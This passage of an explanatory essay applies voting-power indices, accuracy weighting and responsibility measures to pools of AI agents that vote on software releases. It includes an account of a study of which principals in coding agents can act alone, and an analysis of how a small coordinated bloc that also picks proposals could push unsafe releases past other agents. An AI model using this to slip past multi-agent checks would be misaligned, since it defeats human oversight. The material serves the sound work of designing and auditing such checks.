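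Homogeneity reasonably describes agents that respond in the same way to the quality of a proposal. All of them are likely to vote for an obviously safe change (a high p) and unlikely to vote for an obviously bad one (a low p). Felsenthal and Machover object that homogeneity makes voters act like "identical clones", so the index no longer measures the effect of the voting rule alone. This objection is weaker when the voters are copies of one model and do vote alike.

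A mixed pool may fit neither assumption. Suppose X and Y build their agents on one model and therefore share p, while Z builds on another and votes independently of them. In [5; 4, 3, 2], Z is pivotal only when X and Y disagree. This now happens a third of the time rather than half, so Z has lost influence even though each agent's number of votes and the quota are unchanged. X and Y are each still pivotal half the time.

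Kurz and Napel's *The roll-call interpretation of the Shapley value with dependent cooperation* connects the Shapley–Shubik index to votes that agents announce one after another in random order. The deciding vote is the first one after which the remaining votes can't change the result. If all the agents have the same probability of voting yes, whatever it is, each one's chance of casting the deciding vote equals its Shapley–Shubik index. This is true even when the agents vote by coin toss, and it is consistent with Straffin's result, which is about whether an agent could change the result by voting the other way. When nine equal agents vote nine to nothing, one of them still casts the deciding vote in the roll call, although none could have changed the result by voting the other way.

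The choice of assumption can affect how a designer should weight groups of agents. Suppose several operators each hold an internal majority vote and send a delegate to a council. One operator has 400 agents and another has 100. If everyone votes by coin toss, an agent in the larger group is pivotal within it about half as often as an agent in the smaller one, because the probability of a tie among the others falls with the square root of the group's size. Penrose's *square root rule* therefore gives the larger group's delegate twice the power of the smaller group's, so that all agents have equal influence. Napel describes a different model, in which the council chooses a point on a scale and agents within each group tend to share preferences. In that model, the larger group's delegate should have four times the power, as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index.

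### Influence or a share of a prize?

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two ideas of voting power. *I-power* is influence over whether a proposal passes. *P-power* is the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman tried to measure influence, while Shapley and Shubik's index came from a theory about dividing a prize. Coleman objected that the usual problem in a voting body is "controlling the action of the collectivity", and that the action's consequences also affect those who voted against it.

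By this distinction, the raw Penrose–Banzhaf index is the better measure of control over a software release, because a release gives the winners no fixed quantity to divide. It is preferably used alongside Coleman's powers to pass and to block. The Shapley–Shubik index is a more natural choice when X, Y and Z vote on how to divide 90 hours of computing time. Under [5; 4, 3, 2], it gives each of them an expected 30 hours.

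Felsenthal and Machover raise two further objections to treating power only as a share of a prize. Bargaining over a prize requires binding agreements before the vote. Such agreements make little sense when the ballot is secret, yet voters surely have power in secret ballots too. A prize of fixed size also can't reflect the difference between a committee that decides by majority and one that needs unanimity.

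Yet the Shapley–Shubik index can also be useful for studying influence if the voters can change the proposal. Napel describes supporters joining in order of enthusiasm, so the pivotal voter is the least enthusiastic one whose support the proposal needs. That voter is in a good position to demand concessions. Agents might bargain in this way when deciding how many users should receive a new release, but they can't if they are only voting yes or no on a finished one.

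The *nucleolus* is another way to divide a prize. It is the division that makes the most dissatisfied coalition as little dissatisfied as possible. With a quota of six, the Shapley–Shubik index would give X 60 of the 90 hours and Y and Z 15 each, but the nucleolus gives X all 90. X can win with either partner, and Y and Z can't win without X, so Y and Z have an incentive to undercut each other. Napel considers the nucleolus a compelling measure for bargaining over a surplus because some models of how voters make and accept offers lead to the same division.

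Other indices count only minimal winning coalitions, in the spirit of Riker's size principle. The Holler–Packel index measures how often a voter belongs to one, and it can give more power to a voter with fewer votes. In Napel's example, [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the voter with 20 votes belongs to two minimal winning coalitions, and each voter with 15 belongs to three. Felsenthal and Machover find the assumptions behind such indices unconvincing. Napel thinks they may suit some questions, and that such a reversal can reveal something interesting about a game.

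Mathematical axioms don't settle the choice between the two main indices. Shapley and Shubik claimed that any other way of assigning power would lead to inconsistency, but Felsenthal and Machover reply that the proof behind this claim covers cooperative games in general and does not carry over to simple games. According to Napel, both indices treat voters in the same position alike, give dummies zero and satisfy a technical condition on combining rules. They differ in what the values must add up to, which is 1 for Shapley–Shubik and the total number of swings divided by 2^(n − 1) for raw Penrose–Banzhaf. The two sides disagree about whether power should have a fixed total.

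The disagreement between the indices matters less if a designer only wants to know which of two agents has more power. In any weighted voting game, both indices rank voters in the same order, and neither gives a voter less power than one with fewer votes.

### Weighting agents by accuracy

Weights don't have to reflect how many agents an operator runs. A designer can also give more weight to agents that are right more often. For a yes-or-no question, Nitzan and Paroush proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that the best rule is a weighted majority vote in which an agent with accuracy p has the weight:

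w = log(p / (1 − p))

This is the logarithm of the agent's odds of being right. The rule assumes that agents err independently and that the designer knows each one's accuracy. In this simple form, it also assumes that safe and unsafe changes are equally common and that approving an unsafe change is as bad as rejecting a safe one.

The weights use logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into a sum, as in any other weighted vote. If an agent is right 80% of the time, its odds of being right are 4 to 1, so its vote that a change is safe multiplies the odds of safety by 4. A vote from an agent that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. An agent that is right half the time has a weight of zero and is a dummy. An agent that is right less often has a negative weight, so its vote is best counted for the other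 side.

Suppose one agent has an accuracy of 0.95 and four others have 0.6. Using natural logarithms, the strong agent's weight is 2.94, and the other four have 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. The strong agent outweighs all the others combined, so it is a dictator, and its Shapley–Shubik index is 1.

If the strong agent's accuracy is 0.8, its weight falls to 1.39. It then needs one ally to outweigh the rest, while the other four can defeat it only if they all agree. The game [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] has the same winning coalitions. The strong agent is pivotal when it joins second, third or fourth out of five, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 3/5. The others share the remaining 2/5 equally, so each has 1/10. The raw Penrose–Banzhaf index is 7/8 for the strong agent and 1/8 for each of the others.

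As the strong agent's accuracy increases, its weight rises smoothly but its power increases in jumps.

| Accuracy of the strong agent | Allies it needs | Its Shapley–Shubik index | Index of each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to about 69% | two | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| about 69% to 83.5% | one | 3/5 | 1/10 |
| above about 83.5% | none | 1 | 0 |

*Ranking of weighted majority rules* describes the two extremes of this family of rules as simple majority and the *expert rule*, under which the most qualified member decides alone. Here, less than 15 percentage points of accuracy separate them. A 100-question test has a standard error of about four points at this level of accuracy, so it can't reliably distinguish an agent that should need an ally from one that should decide everything. Whoever chooses the test questions can therefore strongly influence who controls the pool.

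Giving up accuracy-based weights can make the group's decisions much less accurate. If the strong agent is right 95% of the time, following it alone is better than taking a simple majority of the five, which is right about 80% of the time. If the strong agent is right 80% of the time, the weighted vote is right 80.5% of the time and a simple majority 75.2%. In that case, the four weaker agents add only half a percentage point to the weighted vote's accuracy, but they prevent the strong agent from releasing anything without an ally. If the strong agent might be compromised, that check probably matters much more than the half point.

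The threshold can also differ from a simple majority. If a harmful release is ten times as bad as a wrongly blocked one, the pool should release only when the combined evidence gives odds of safety above 10 to 1. The agent with an accuracy of 0.95 is then no longer a dictator. If two of the other agents support it and two oppose it, their votes cancel out and its own odds of 19 to 1 are enough for release. If one supports it and three oppose it, the odds fall to about 8 to 1 and the release fails. The other four cannot reach the threshold without the strong agent even if they all vote yes, so it is a veto player that needs two allies.

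*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses log-odds weights to combine the answers of several language models, and Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend these weights to questions with more than two possible answers. Ai and colleagues proved that equal weights are best when all agents are equally accurate, and that the weighted vote is more accurate than any single agent unless one agent's weight is at least the combined weight of the others. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, which can be expensive to obtain, so they also estimate it from how often the models' answers agree.

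These results depend heavily on the agents making errors independently, though Ai and colleagues also extend their theory to cases where they don't. If the four agents with an accuracy of 0.6 always voted alike, they would still outweigh the agent with an accuracy of 0.8. The pool would then be right only 60% of the time, because it would be counting the same evidence four times.

### Computing the indices

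Listing every coalition is easy for three operators, but the number of coalitions doubles with each additional voter. *InfluenceNet* (Kempinski and Kachman, 2025) gives the totals as 1,024 for ten agents and 1,048,576 for twenty. A computer can check a million coalitions quickly, but not the roughly 10^30 that 100 agents can form.

Probably no fast method can compute these indices exactly for all weights. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley–Shubik index is *#P-complete*, and Prasad and Kelly proved the same for the Penrose–Banzhaf index, as *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) recounts. #P is a class of problems about counting solutions, and a fast method for any #P-complete problem would provide fast methods for the whole class. Determining whether adding voters could change a given voter's power appears to be even harder.

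These results concern the worst case, in which the weights can be very large numbers. When the weights are small whole numbers, *dynamic programming* is much faster than listing coalitions, because it only counts how many coalitions have each total weight. To find X's power in [5; 4, 3, 2], we start with the empty coalition, which has a total of 0. Y either stays out or adds 3, so the possible totals are 0 and 3. Z either stays out or adds 2, so the possible totals become 0, 2, 3 and 5. X has four votes, so it is pivotal when the others have between one and four, which happens in two of the four cases.

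This saves no work with three voters, but it saves a lot in a large pool, where a huge number of coalitions share each total. With 100 voters and a quota of 500, finding one voter's Penrose–Banzhaf index takes about 50,000 steps, while checking coalitions one by one would mean going through about 6 × 10^29 of them. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the program also has to record how many members each coalition has.

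Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, found faster ways to compute the power indices of all n voters in a game with quota q. For the Penrose–Banzhaf index, the number of steps falls from roughly proportional to nq, with the best earlier methods, to about n + q log q. For the Shapley–Shubik index, it falls from about n²q to nq log q. Both methods still take longer as the quota grows, so they are slow when weights have many digits, as blockchain token balances can. Rounding the weights helps, but it can change which coalitions win.

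A program can also estimate the indices by *sampling*. It draws random coalitions for the Penrose–Banzhaf index, or random orderings for the Shapley–Shubik index, and records how often each voter is pivotal. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, however large the pool is. That is accurate enough for voters with substantial power, but it can't reliably distinguish a dummy from a voter that is pivotal once in a million cases. This weakness is hard to avoid, since Kakimura and Terai report that even estimating the Shapley–Shubik index to within a constant factor is intractable unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

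Kempinski and Kachman used samples of 10,000 to train neural networks that predict both indices for a related family of games. The networks did worse on pools of sizes that weren't in their training data. For a pool of AI agents with small whole-number weights, dynamic programming computes the indices exactly without training, so there is little reason to use such a network.

The indices are easier still to compute for pools of identical agents, because only the number in favour matters. With one vote each, every agent has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/n. Its raw Penrose–Banzhaf index is the number of ways to choose q − 1 supporters from the other n − 1 agents, divided by 2^(n − 1). If the pool contains a few types of agent, each with its own weight, a program only has to count how many of each type are in favour. Thirty agents in three types of ten can form more than a billion coalitions,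 but these reduce to 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 cases. Agents of the same type must have equal weights, but they don't have to vote alike.

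## Which agents control one particular outcome?

A power index doesn't depend on how any particular vote turns out. When nine agents vote separately with a quota of five, each has a raw Penrose–Banzhaf index of about 27%, whether the pool goes on to approve a release by nine votes to none or by five to four. Someone investigating a harmful release wants to know about that release in particular. Asking which agents controlled it can mean three things:

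- Which groups of agents could have forced it?
- Which agents were likely to be decisive, judging before the vote?
- Which agents made the difference, given how everyone voted?

Power indices answer only the question about likelihood before the vote.

Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, calls a coalition *alpha-effective* for a result if it can guarantee that result. In a voting pool, these are the winning coalitions. The same 126 groups of five could have forced the release in both votes. Every member voted yes in all 126 groups in the 9–0 vote, but in only one group in the 5–4 vote.

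Being decisive is also different from getting one's way. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) divides a voter's success into decisiveness and luck. If everyone votes by coin toss, an agent in this pool gets its way about 64% of the time but is decisive only 27% of the time, and the rest of its success is luck. If all nine agents always vote the same way, each always gets its way and is never decisive. Penrose's formula linking success to decisiveness does not hold in that case. The paper proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely.

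### When no single vote makes the difference

In the 5–4 vote, each of the five supporters was decisive, because the release would have failed if any one of them had voted no. In the 9–0 vote, no agent was decisive, because the release would still have passed with eight votes if one had voted no. This outcome is *overdetermined*, meaning it had more than enough causes. If a vote counts as a cause only when the outcome would not have happened without it, none of the nine votes caused the release, although together they plainly did.

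Legal scholars deal with such cases by asking whether an event was a necessary element of a sufficient set, or *NESS*. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains that an event passes this test if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. Every vote in the 9–0 decision passes, since each belongs to 70 of the 126 groups of five. But each supporting vote in the 5–4 decision passes too, so the test doesn't distinguish a deciding vote from an unneeded one.

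Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a *degree of responsibility*:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other votes that must change before an agent's vote becomes decisive. In the 9–0 vote, four other agents would have to switch to no, leaving a count of five to four. So k is 4, and each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/5. In the 5–4 vote, each supporter is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The four opponents have a degree of 0 because their votes didn't help cause the release.

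These numbers measure how close each agent came to being decisive. They are not shares of a total, and they add up to 9/5 in the 9–0 vote and 5 in the 5–4 vote. An agent's degree depends on the quota as well as the count. Under unanimity, every agent in a 9–0 vote has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have stopped the release. With a quota of six, a 5–4 majority in favour isn't enough, and each of the four opponents has a degree of 1 for blocking the release.

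The calculation uses the actual votes, which an agent may not have known when it voted. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility that an agent should expect, given its beliefs. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. In the pool of nine, an agent that votes yes while believing that the others will toss coins has a degree of blame of about 0.43 for a release. If it is certain that the others will all vote yes, its degree of blame is 0.2.

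*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they may incur. If such an agent used the 1/(1 + k) formula, it would have less reason to be cautious when joining a large majority than when it expected a close vote.

### Objections to the formula

Halpern admits that the definition is "naive". He suggests that responsibility might instead halve with each vote that has to change, giving 1/2^k for k changes, or that it might depend on how many different changes would make a vote decisive.

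*A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2008) proposes a measure of the second kind. It considers every combination of agents that voted yes and would have been enough to pass the proposal. An agent's responsibility is the share of these combinations that would not be enough without that agent. This is Coleman's power to block, calculated as if the supporters were the only voters. The table gives all three measures for each supporter of a release with a quota of five.

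| Vote | k | 1/(1 + k) | 1/2^k | Felsenthal and Machover's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 7–2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 8–1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 9–0 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

All three measures of responsibility fall as the majority grows, but at very different rates. An agent in a 9–0 vote is a fifth as responsible as a deciding voter by one measure and a sixteenth by another, and we cannot tell from the vote alone which measure is right.

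Felsenthal and Machover leave out the opponents partly because a no vote may be the default or may involve no action at all. This suits software releases. They also argue against turning responsibility into shares of a fixed total. Suppose everyone votes yes in [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The largest voter's share is 11/23. If it first absorbs one of the voters with a single vote, its share falls slightly, to 17/36, even though it now casts more votes for the proposal. Its absolute responsibility is 1 in both cases, because nothing can pass without it.

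A more serious problem for pools of AI agents is that the result depends on which votes could have changed separately. In an example from Halpern, one voter has eight votes, another has three, and both support the same candidate. If the larger voter must cast all its votes together, its degree of responsibility is 1 and the smaller voter's is 0. If the larger voter can divide its votes, the smaller voter's degree rises to 1/2, because a 4–4 split would have made the smaller voter decisive. It would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger voter had 1,000.

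The same thing happens with operators X, Y and Z when the quota is seven and all nine agents vote yes. If the operators vote as blocs, X and Y each have a degree of 1, and Z, a dummy, has a degree of 0. If X could have divided its four votes, Z's degree is 1/2. If all nine agents vote separately, each agent's degree is 1/3. An investigator therefore has to find out who could have changed which votes before calculating any degrees.

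The formula also leaves out some of what people mean by responsibility. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum asked 208 people to rate committee members' responsibility, using 170 different votes. Ratings rose as a member came closer to being decisive, as the formula predicts. But people also gave higher ratings to members who voted against their own party or most of the committee. If people judge AI agents similarly, they would probably blame a normally strict security reviewer more than a lenient one for approving the same unsafe change, even if the two votes counted equally.

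Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, reject the idea that one thing can be more of a cause than another. They argue that we can apportion blame using other quantities, such as how much pollution each person caused. A vote that passes or fails has no such amount to divide, but an investigator can still report k. In the 9–0 vote, four other votes would have had to change, and reporting that doesn't require choosing between 0.20, 0.06 and 0.27.

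### Could anyone have prevented it alone?

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) use a stricter standard. An agent is responsible only if, at some point, it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. When nine agents vote simultaneously under majority rule, none of them meets this standard, even in a 5–4 vote, because no agent can guarantee a result by itself. Naumov and Tao call this absence of a responsible agent a *responsibility gap*.

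They prove that if everyone can see what has already happened, a yes-or-no procedure avoids such gaps only if it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that however events unfold, one agent can at some point settle the matter either way. That agent may differ from case to case. If the nine agents vote in turn and the first eight split four to four, the ninth can settle the vote either way. If the first five all vote yes, no agent ever can. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) similarly concludes that procedures that never spread responsibility among several agents must be elected dictatorships.

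In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by majority. The dean is always responsible for the outcome, even when the committee decides, because the dean could have decided the other way at the start, while no committee member is ever individually responsible. By this reasoning, an operator that leaves a release decision to a pool of agents, when it could have made the decision itself, is responsible for whatever the pool decides.

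Under this standard, agents can also be responsible for one outcome but not for its opposite. Naumov and Tao describe a missile launch that needs an order from the president and two officers turning their keys at the same time. If the launch happens, all three are responsible, since any of them could have stopped it. If it doesn't happen, nobody is, because none of them could have ensured it alone. Likewise, when a release needs every agent's approval, all the agents are responsible if a harmful change gets through, but none is if the pool blocks an urgent repair.

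### Which participants can act alone?

Researchers can work out which groups could cause a harmful action before it happens, even though there are no votes to examine yet. In *AuthorityLens* (September 2026), Chen, Jing and colleagues did this for three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a file of credentials, and determined which participants could produce each outcome under 13 configurations.

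The participants, which Chen and colleagues call *principals*, include the main AI assistant, the human user, AI reviewers and any additional agents. If we treat an outcome as a proposal, their *minimal sufficient coalition* is a minimal winning coalition, so each configuration amounts to a collection of 599 simple games. The match is not exact, because the principals present can change while the software runs, and Chen and colleagues combine the coalitions from every set of principals that can be present.

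They calculate three measures:

- *System Authority* is the share of the 599 outcomes that at least one group can produce.
- *Authority Separation* is the size of the smallest group that can produce an outcome, averaged over the outcomes that are possible.
- *Principal Authority* is calculated for one principal. For each outcome, the principal scores 1/d, where d is the size of the smallest minimal coalition it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. The measure is the average score over all 599 outcomes.

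When Codex is set to ask for approval, the assistant can produce 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's consent. The other two are impossible. System Authority is therefore 597/599, or 0.997, and Authority Separation is (318 + 2 × 279)/597, or 1.467. The assistant's Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764, and the user's is (279/2)/599, or 0.233.

Under Full Access, the assistant can produce all 599 outcomes alone, up from 53% of them. Only two of the 599 were impossible before. Full Access therefore adds little to what the whole system can do, but it means 279 outcomes no longer need the user's consent.

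The table shows how many principals each outcome needs in most of the configurations. "Model Review" adds an AI reviewer to Gemini CLI.

| Configuration | One principal | Two | Three | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 |
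| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 |

A configuration's name can be misleading about who has control. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts file editing, but a single agent can still produce the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode reduces the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

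The measures don't reflect how carefully a principal reviews requests. Codex's Ask and Auto modes have identical numbers, although a person approves requests in one and an AI reviewer does in the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people accept most permission prompts. The measures also give every outcome equal weight, regardless of how harmful or likely it is. If Chen and colleagues missed a way of producing some outcome, it may need fewer principals than they report, so their figures could overstate how much protection a configuration provides.

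### Replication and separation

Adding an agent can affect control in two opposite ways. In *replication*, the new agent receives the same authority as the original agent and can act without the original agent. In *separation*, the new agent's consent becomes necessary, so the original agent can no longer act alone.

Suppose agent A can produce an outcome by itself. If agent B has the same authority, the game becomes [1; 1, 1], which was also the rule for an engineer's change at Manji's start-up. If A instead needs consent from a reviewer R, the game becomes [2; 1, 1].

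| Measure, for each of the two agents | Replication, [1; 1, 1] | Separation, [2; 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Principal Authority for this outcome | 1 | 1/2 |
| Coleman's power to pass | 1 | 1/3 |
| Coleman's power to block | 1/3 | 1 |
| Raw Penrose–Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two main power indices again don't show the difference. Principal Authority does, because it isn't a share of a fixed total. Adding B doesn't reduce what A can do alone, so A's score stays at 1.

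Chen and colleagues found both replication and separation. Codex can create further assistants, each with the same Principal Authority as the main one. In OpenCode, even an agent intended for exploring code can produce all 537 outcomes alone. Replication is partial in Gemini CLI's Default mode, where the main assistant scores 0.527 and an agent called Investigator scores 0.115. Separation appears when Model Review is added to Gemini CLI's Yolo mode. The assistant's Principal Authority falls from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer gets 0.450.

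The AI reviewer in Codex's Auto mode has to approve 279 outcomes, and it can also produce 134 outcomes by itself. Adding such a reviewer therefore puts a check on the assistant but also introduces another agent that may need checking.

Principal Authority doesn't show whether a principal is indispensable. Suppose two assistants can each produce an outcome, but only with the user's consent. This is the game [3; 1, 1, 2], with the user listed last. All three principals score 1/2. The user is a veto player, like X in [6; 4, 3, 2], but either assistant can replace the other. Coleman's power to block distinguishes the user from the assistants.

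The distinction matters most when one agent may be compromised. If each of ten agents can delete a database alone, all ten must refrain to prevent the deletion, whereas one refusal is enough if all ten must agree. An agent added to a voting pool usually falls between these extremes, because it has one vote but can neither act alone nor veto a proposal.

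## How large must a bloc be to control a vote without a majority?

A bloc needs a majority to be certain of winning, but it may need far fewer votes to win most of the time. Lionel Penrose made this point in 1946, in the paper that introduced his measure of voting power. A *resolute* bloc always votes together. If everyone else is *indifferent*, meaning each votes yes or no at random, their votes mostly cancel out and a small bloc can decide the outcome.

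### A bloc among coin-tossers

Suppose a bloc has b agents, n other agents each toss a fair coin, and the majority wins. On average, n/2 of the others side with the bloc, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The bloc loses if fewer than (n − b)/2 of them side with it. That is b/2 below the average, or b/√n standard deviations. When n is large, the number siding with the bloc closely follows a normal distribution, so:

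probability that the bloc gets its way ≈ Φ(b/√n)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean.

If 10,000 other agents vote independently, each with even odds of siding with the bloc, an average of 5,000 will side with it, with a standard deviation of 50. A bloc of 100 loses only if fewer than 4,950 do, which is one standard deviation below the average, so it wins about 84% of votes. A bloc of 200 wins about 98%, although it makes up only 2% of the pool.

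| Agents outside the bloc | Bloc that wins 84% of votes | Bloc that wins 98% of votes | Larger bloc's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The formula is accurate even for nine agents with a quota of five. If operator X's four agents vote as a bloc and the other five each decide by a coin toss, X loses only when all five oppose it. X gets its way in 31 of 32 cases, or 96.9%, and the formula gives 96.3%. If the other two operators also vote as blocs, X gets its way only 75% of the time, so much of its advantage comes from the other agents being unorganised.

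Penrose's formula for success gives a bloc a raw Penrose–Banzhaf index of 2Φ(b/√n) − 1, where b is the bloc's size, n is the number of voters who decide by coin toss, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With n = 10,000, a bloc of 100 is pivotal in 68% of votes and a bloc of 200 in 95%.

### What if the others lean against the bloc?

If each of the other agents sides with the bloc with probability p, the bloc's chance of winning becomes:

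Φ((b − (1 − 2p)n) / (2√(np(1 − p))))

To have even odds of winning, the bloc now has to make up an expected deficit of (1 − 2p)n votes. With 10,000 other agents and p = 0.45, about 4,500 side with the bloc and 5,500 oppose it, so the bloc needs about 1,000 members.

| Chance that each other agent sides with the bloc | Bloc of 100 wins | Bloc of 200 wins | Bloc needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
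| 51% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | none |
| 50% | 84% | 98% | none |
| 49.5% | 50% | 84% | 100 |
| 49% | 16% | 50% | 200 |
| 45% | almost never | almost never | 1,000 |

A lean of half a percentage point against the bloc cancels the advantage of 100 members. The effect worsens in larger pools because the deficit grows in proportion to n, while random variation grows only with the square root of n. Among a million agents, a bloc of 1,000 wins 84% of votes if the others are indifferent, but it would need 100,000 members for even odds if p were 0.45.

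Penrose's result therefore applies to questions on which the rest of the pool is almost evenly divided. A bloc of 200 could not get an unsafe release past 10,000 other agents if each of them had a 55% chance of recognising the danger and voting no. But when the others cannot judge a release, the bloc could often decide the vote. Anyone who controls a bloc and also chooses the proposals can look for such cases.

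A rival bloc also reduces the advantage. Suppose blocs of 200 and 150 each choose a side by coin toss, and 10,000 other agents do the same individually. The two blocs almost always win when they agree, but when they disagree, the larger has a net advantage of only 50 votes and wins 69% of the time. Overall, the larger bloc wins about 85% of the time, compared with 98% without the rival. If the rival also had 200 members, each bloc would win 75% of the time.

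### Oceanic games

In Penrose's example, the bloc's share of the pool can shrink as the pool grows. Milnor and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games II*, studied games in which a few large voters keep fixed shares and infinitely many tiny voters share the rest of the vote. They called the tiny voters an *ocean* to suggest their complete lack of order or cohesion, and these games became known as *oceanic games*.

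Consider one bloc with a share w of all votes, where w is less than half, and a quota of half. To find its Shapley–Shubik index, let everyone join a coalition in random order. The ocean joins at a steady rate, and the bloc is equally likely to arrive at any moment. A bloc with 20% is pivotal if between 30% and 50% of all votes have already joined when it arrives. Since the ocean holds 80% of the votes, this happens while the joined part of the ocean grows from 37.5% to 62.5%. The bloc arrives in that interval a quarter of the time, so its index is 25%. In general:

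Shapley–Shubik index of the bloc = w / (1 − w)

By this formula, a bloc with 10% of the votes has 11% of the power, one with 30% has 43%, and one with 40% has 67%. The power share of a bloc short of a majority is therefore never more than twice its vote share. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* proves that the ratio of large voters' combined power to their share of the votes can't exceed a small constant under the Shapley–Shubik index but has no limit under the Banzhaf index.

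Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, worked out the Penrose–Banzhaf index for the same kind of game. If each of the infinitely many tiny voters in the ocean tosses a coin, half of the ocean's votes are always in favour, so we can remove the ocean and subtract half its weight from the quota. With a 20% bloc and a 50% quota, the ocean supplies 40%, leaving 10% for the large voters. The bloc can supply this alone, so its index approaches 1.

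*Shareholder Voting Power and Corporate Governance* (Leech, 2001) gives an example with one holder of 30% and 70 holders of 1% each, where a proposal needs 51% to pass. The large holder is pivotal with probability 0.9994, and each small holder with probability 0.00014. The large holder's Shapley–Shubik index is only 30/71, or 42%.

The quota affects the two indices differently. Under a two-thirds quota, a 20% bloc still has a Shapley–Shubik index of 25%, but its Penrose–Banzhaf index approaches zero. If the other voters decide by coin toss, they cast 40% of all votes in favour, and the bloc's 20% brings the total to only 60%. The bloc would need at least a third of all votes to pass proposals. It could get its way by voting no, but the proposal would have failed anyway.

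Having more than one large voter can also change the result sharply. *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies* (Leech, 2010) calculates both indices for several combinations of large voters. With holders of 30% and 10% and a quota of 51%, the Shapley–Shubik indices are 42% and 8%, but under the Penrose–Banzhaf index the larger holder has all the power and the smaller one has none. If three voters hold 30%, 20% and 10% and an ocean of small voters holds the remaining 40%, the three are in the same positions as X, Y and Z in [6; 4, 3, 2], where X is a veto player.

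### Why the indices disagree

The gap comes from the two assumptions Straffin identified. The Penrose–Banzhaf index assumes independence, under which almost exactly half of a large ocean always votes yes, while the Shapley–Shubik index assumes homogeneity, under which the share voting yes is equally likely to take any value.

With 10,000 small voters and a bloc of 100, the bloc is pivotal when between about 49.5% and 50.5% of the small voters vote yes. If each of them tosses a coin, the vote is that close 68% of the time. If every share of yes votes is equally likely, it is that close 1% of the time. These two probabilities are the bloc's two indices, and they differ because they rest on different assumptions about how the others vote.

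Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, argues against using the Banzhaf index in such games. In one example, three large voters have 40, 30 and 20 votes, an ocean of small voters has 10, and the quota is 55. As the number of small voters grows, the normalised index gives all the power to the ocean. If the largest voter gives up a tiny part of its weight to the ocean, its share of the power jumps from 0 to 1/3, even though giving away votes should not make a voter more powerful.

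The anomaly comes from normalising the index. With five votes from half the ocean, the voters with 30 and 20 reach the quota almost exactly, so small voters often decide the outcome. Each small voter's raw index is tiny, but the sum of these indices keeps growing as the number of small voters grows. The largest voter's raw index rises with its weight, as it should, from 1/2 with slightly less than 40 votes to 5/8 with exactly 40 and 3/4 with slightly more. Weber's example is therefore another reason to avoid the normalised index, but it doesn't count against the raw one.

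In a pool that votes on software releases, a small bloc will therefore seldom matter if most changes are obviously safe or unsafe. It may matter a great deal if the pool sees only difficult cases that earlier checks could not settle, provided the other agents judge those cases independently.

### Minority control of companies

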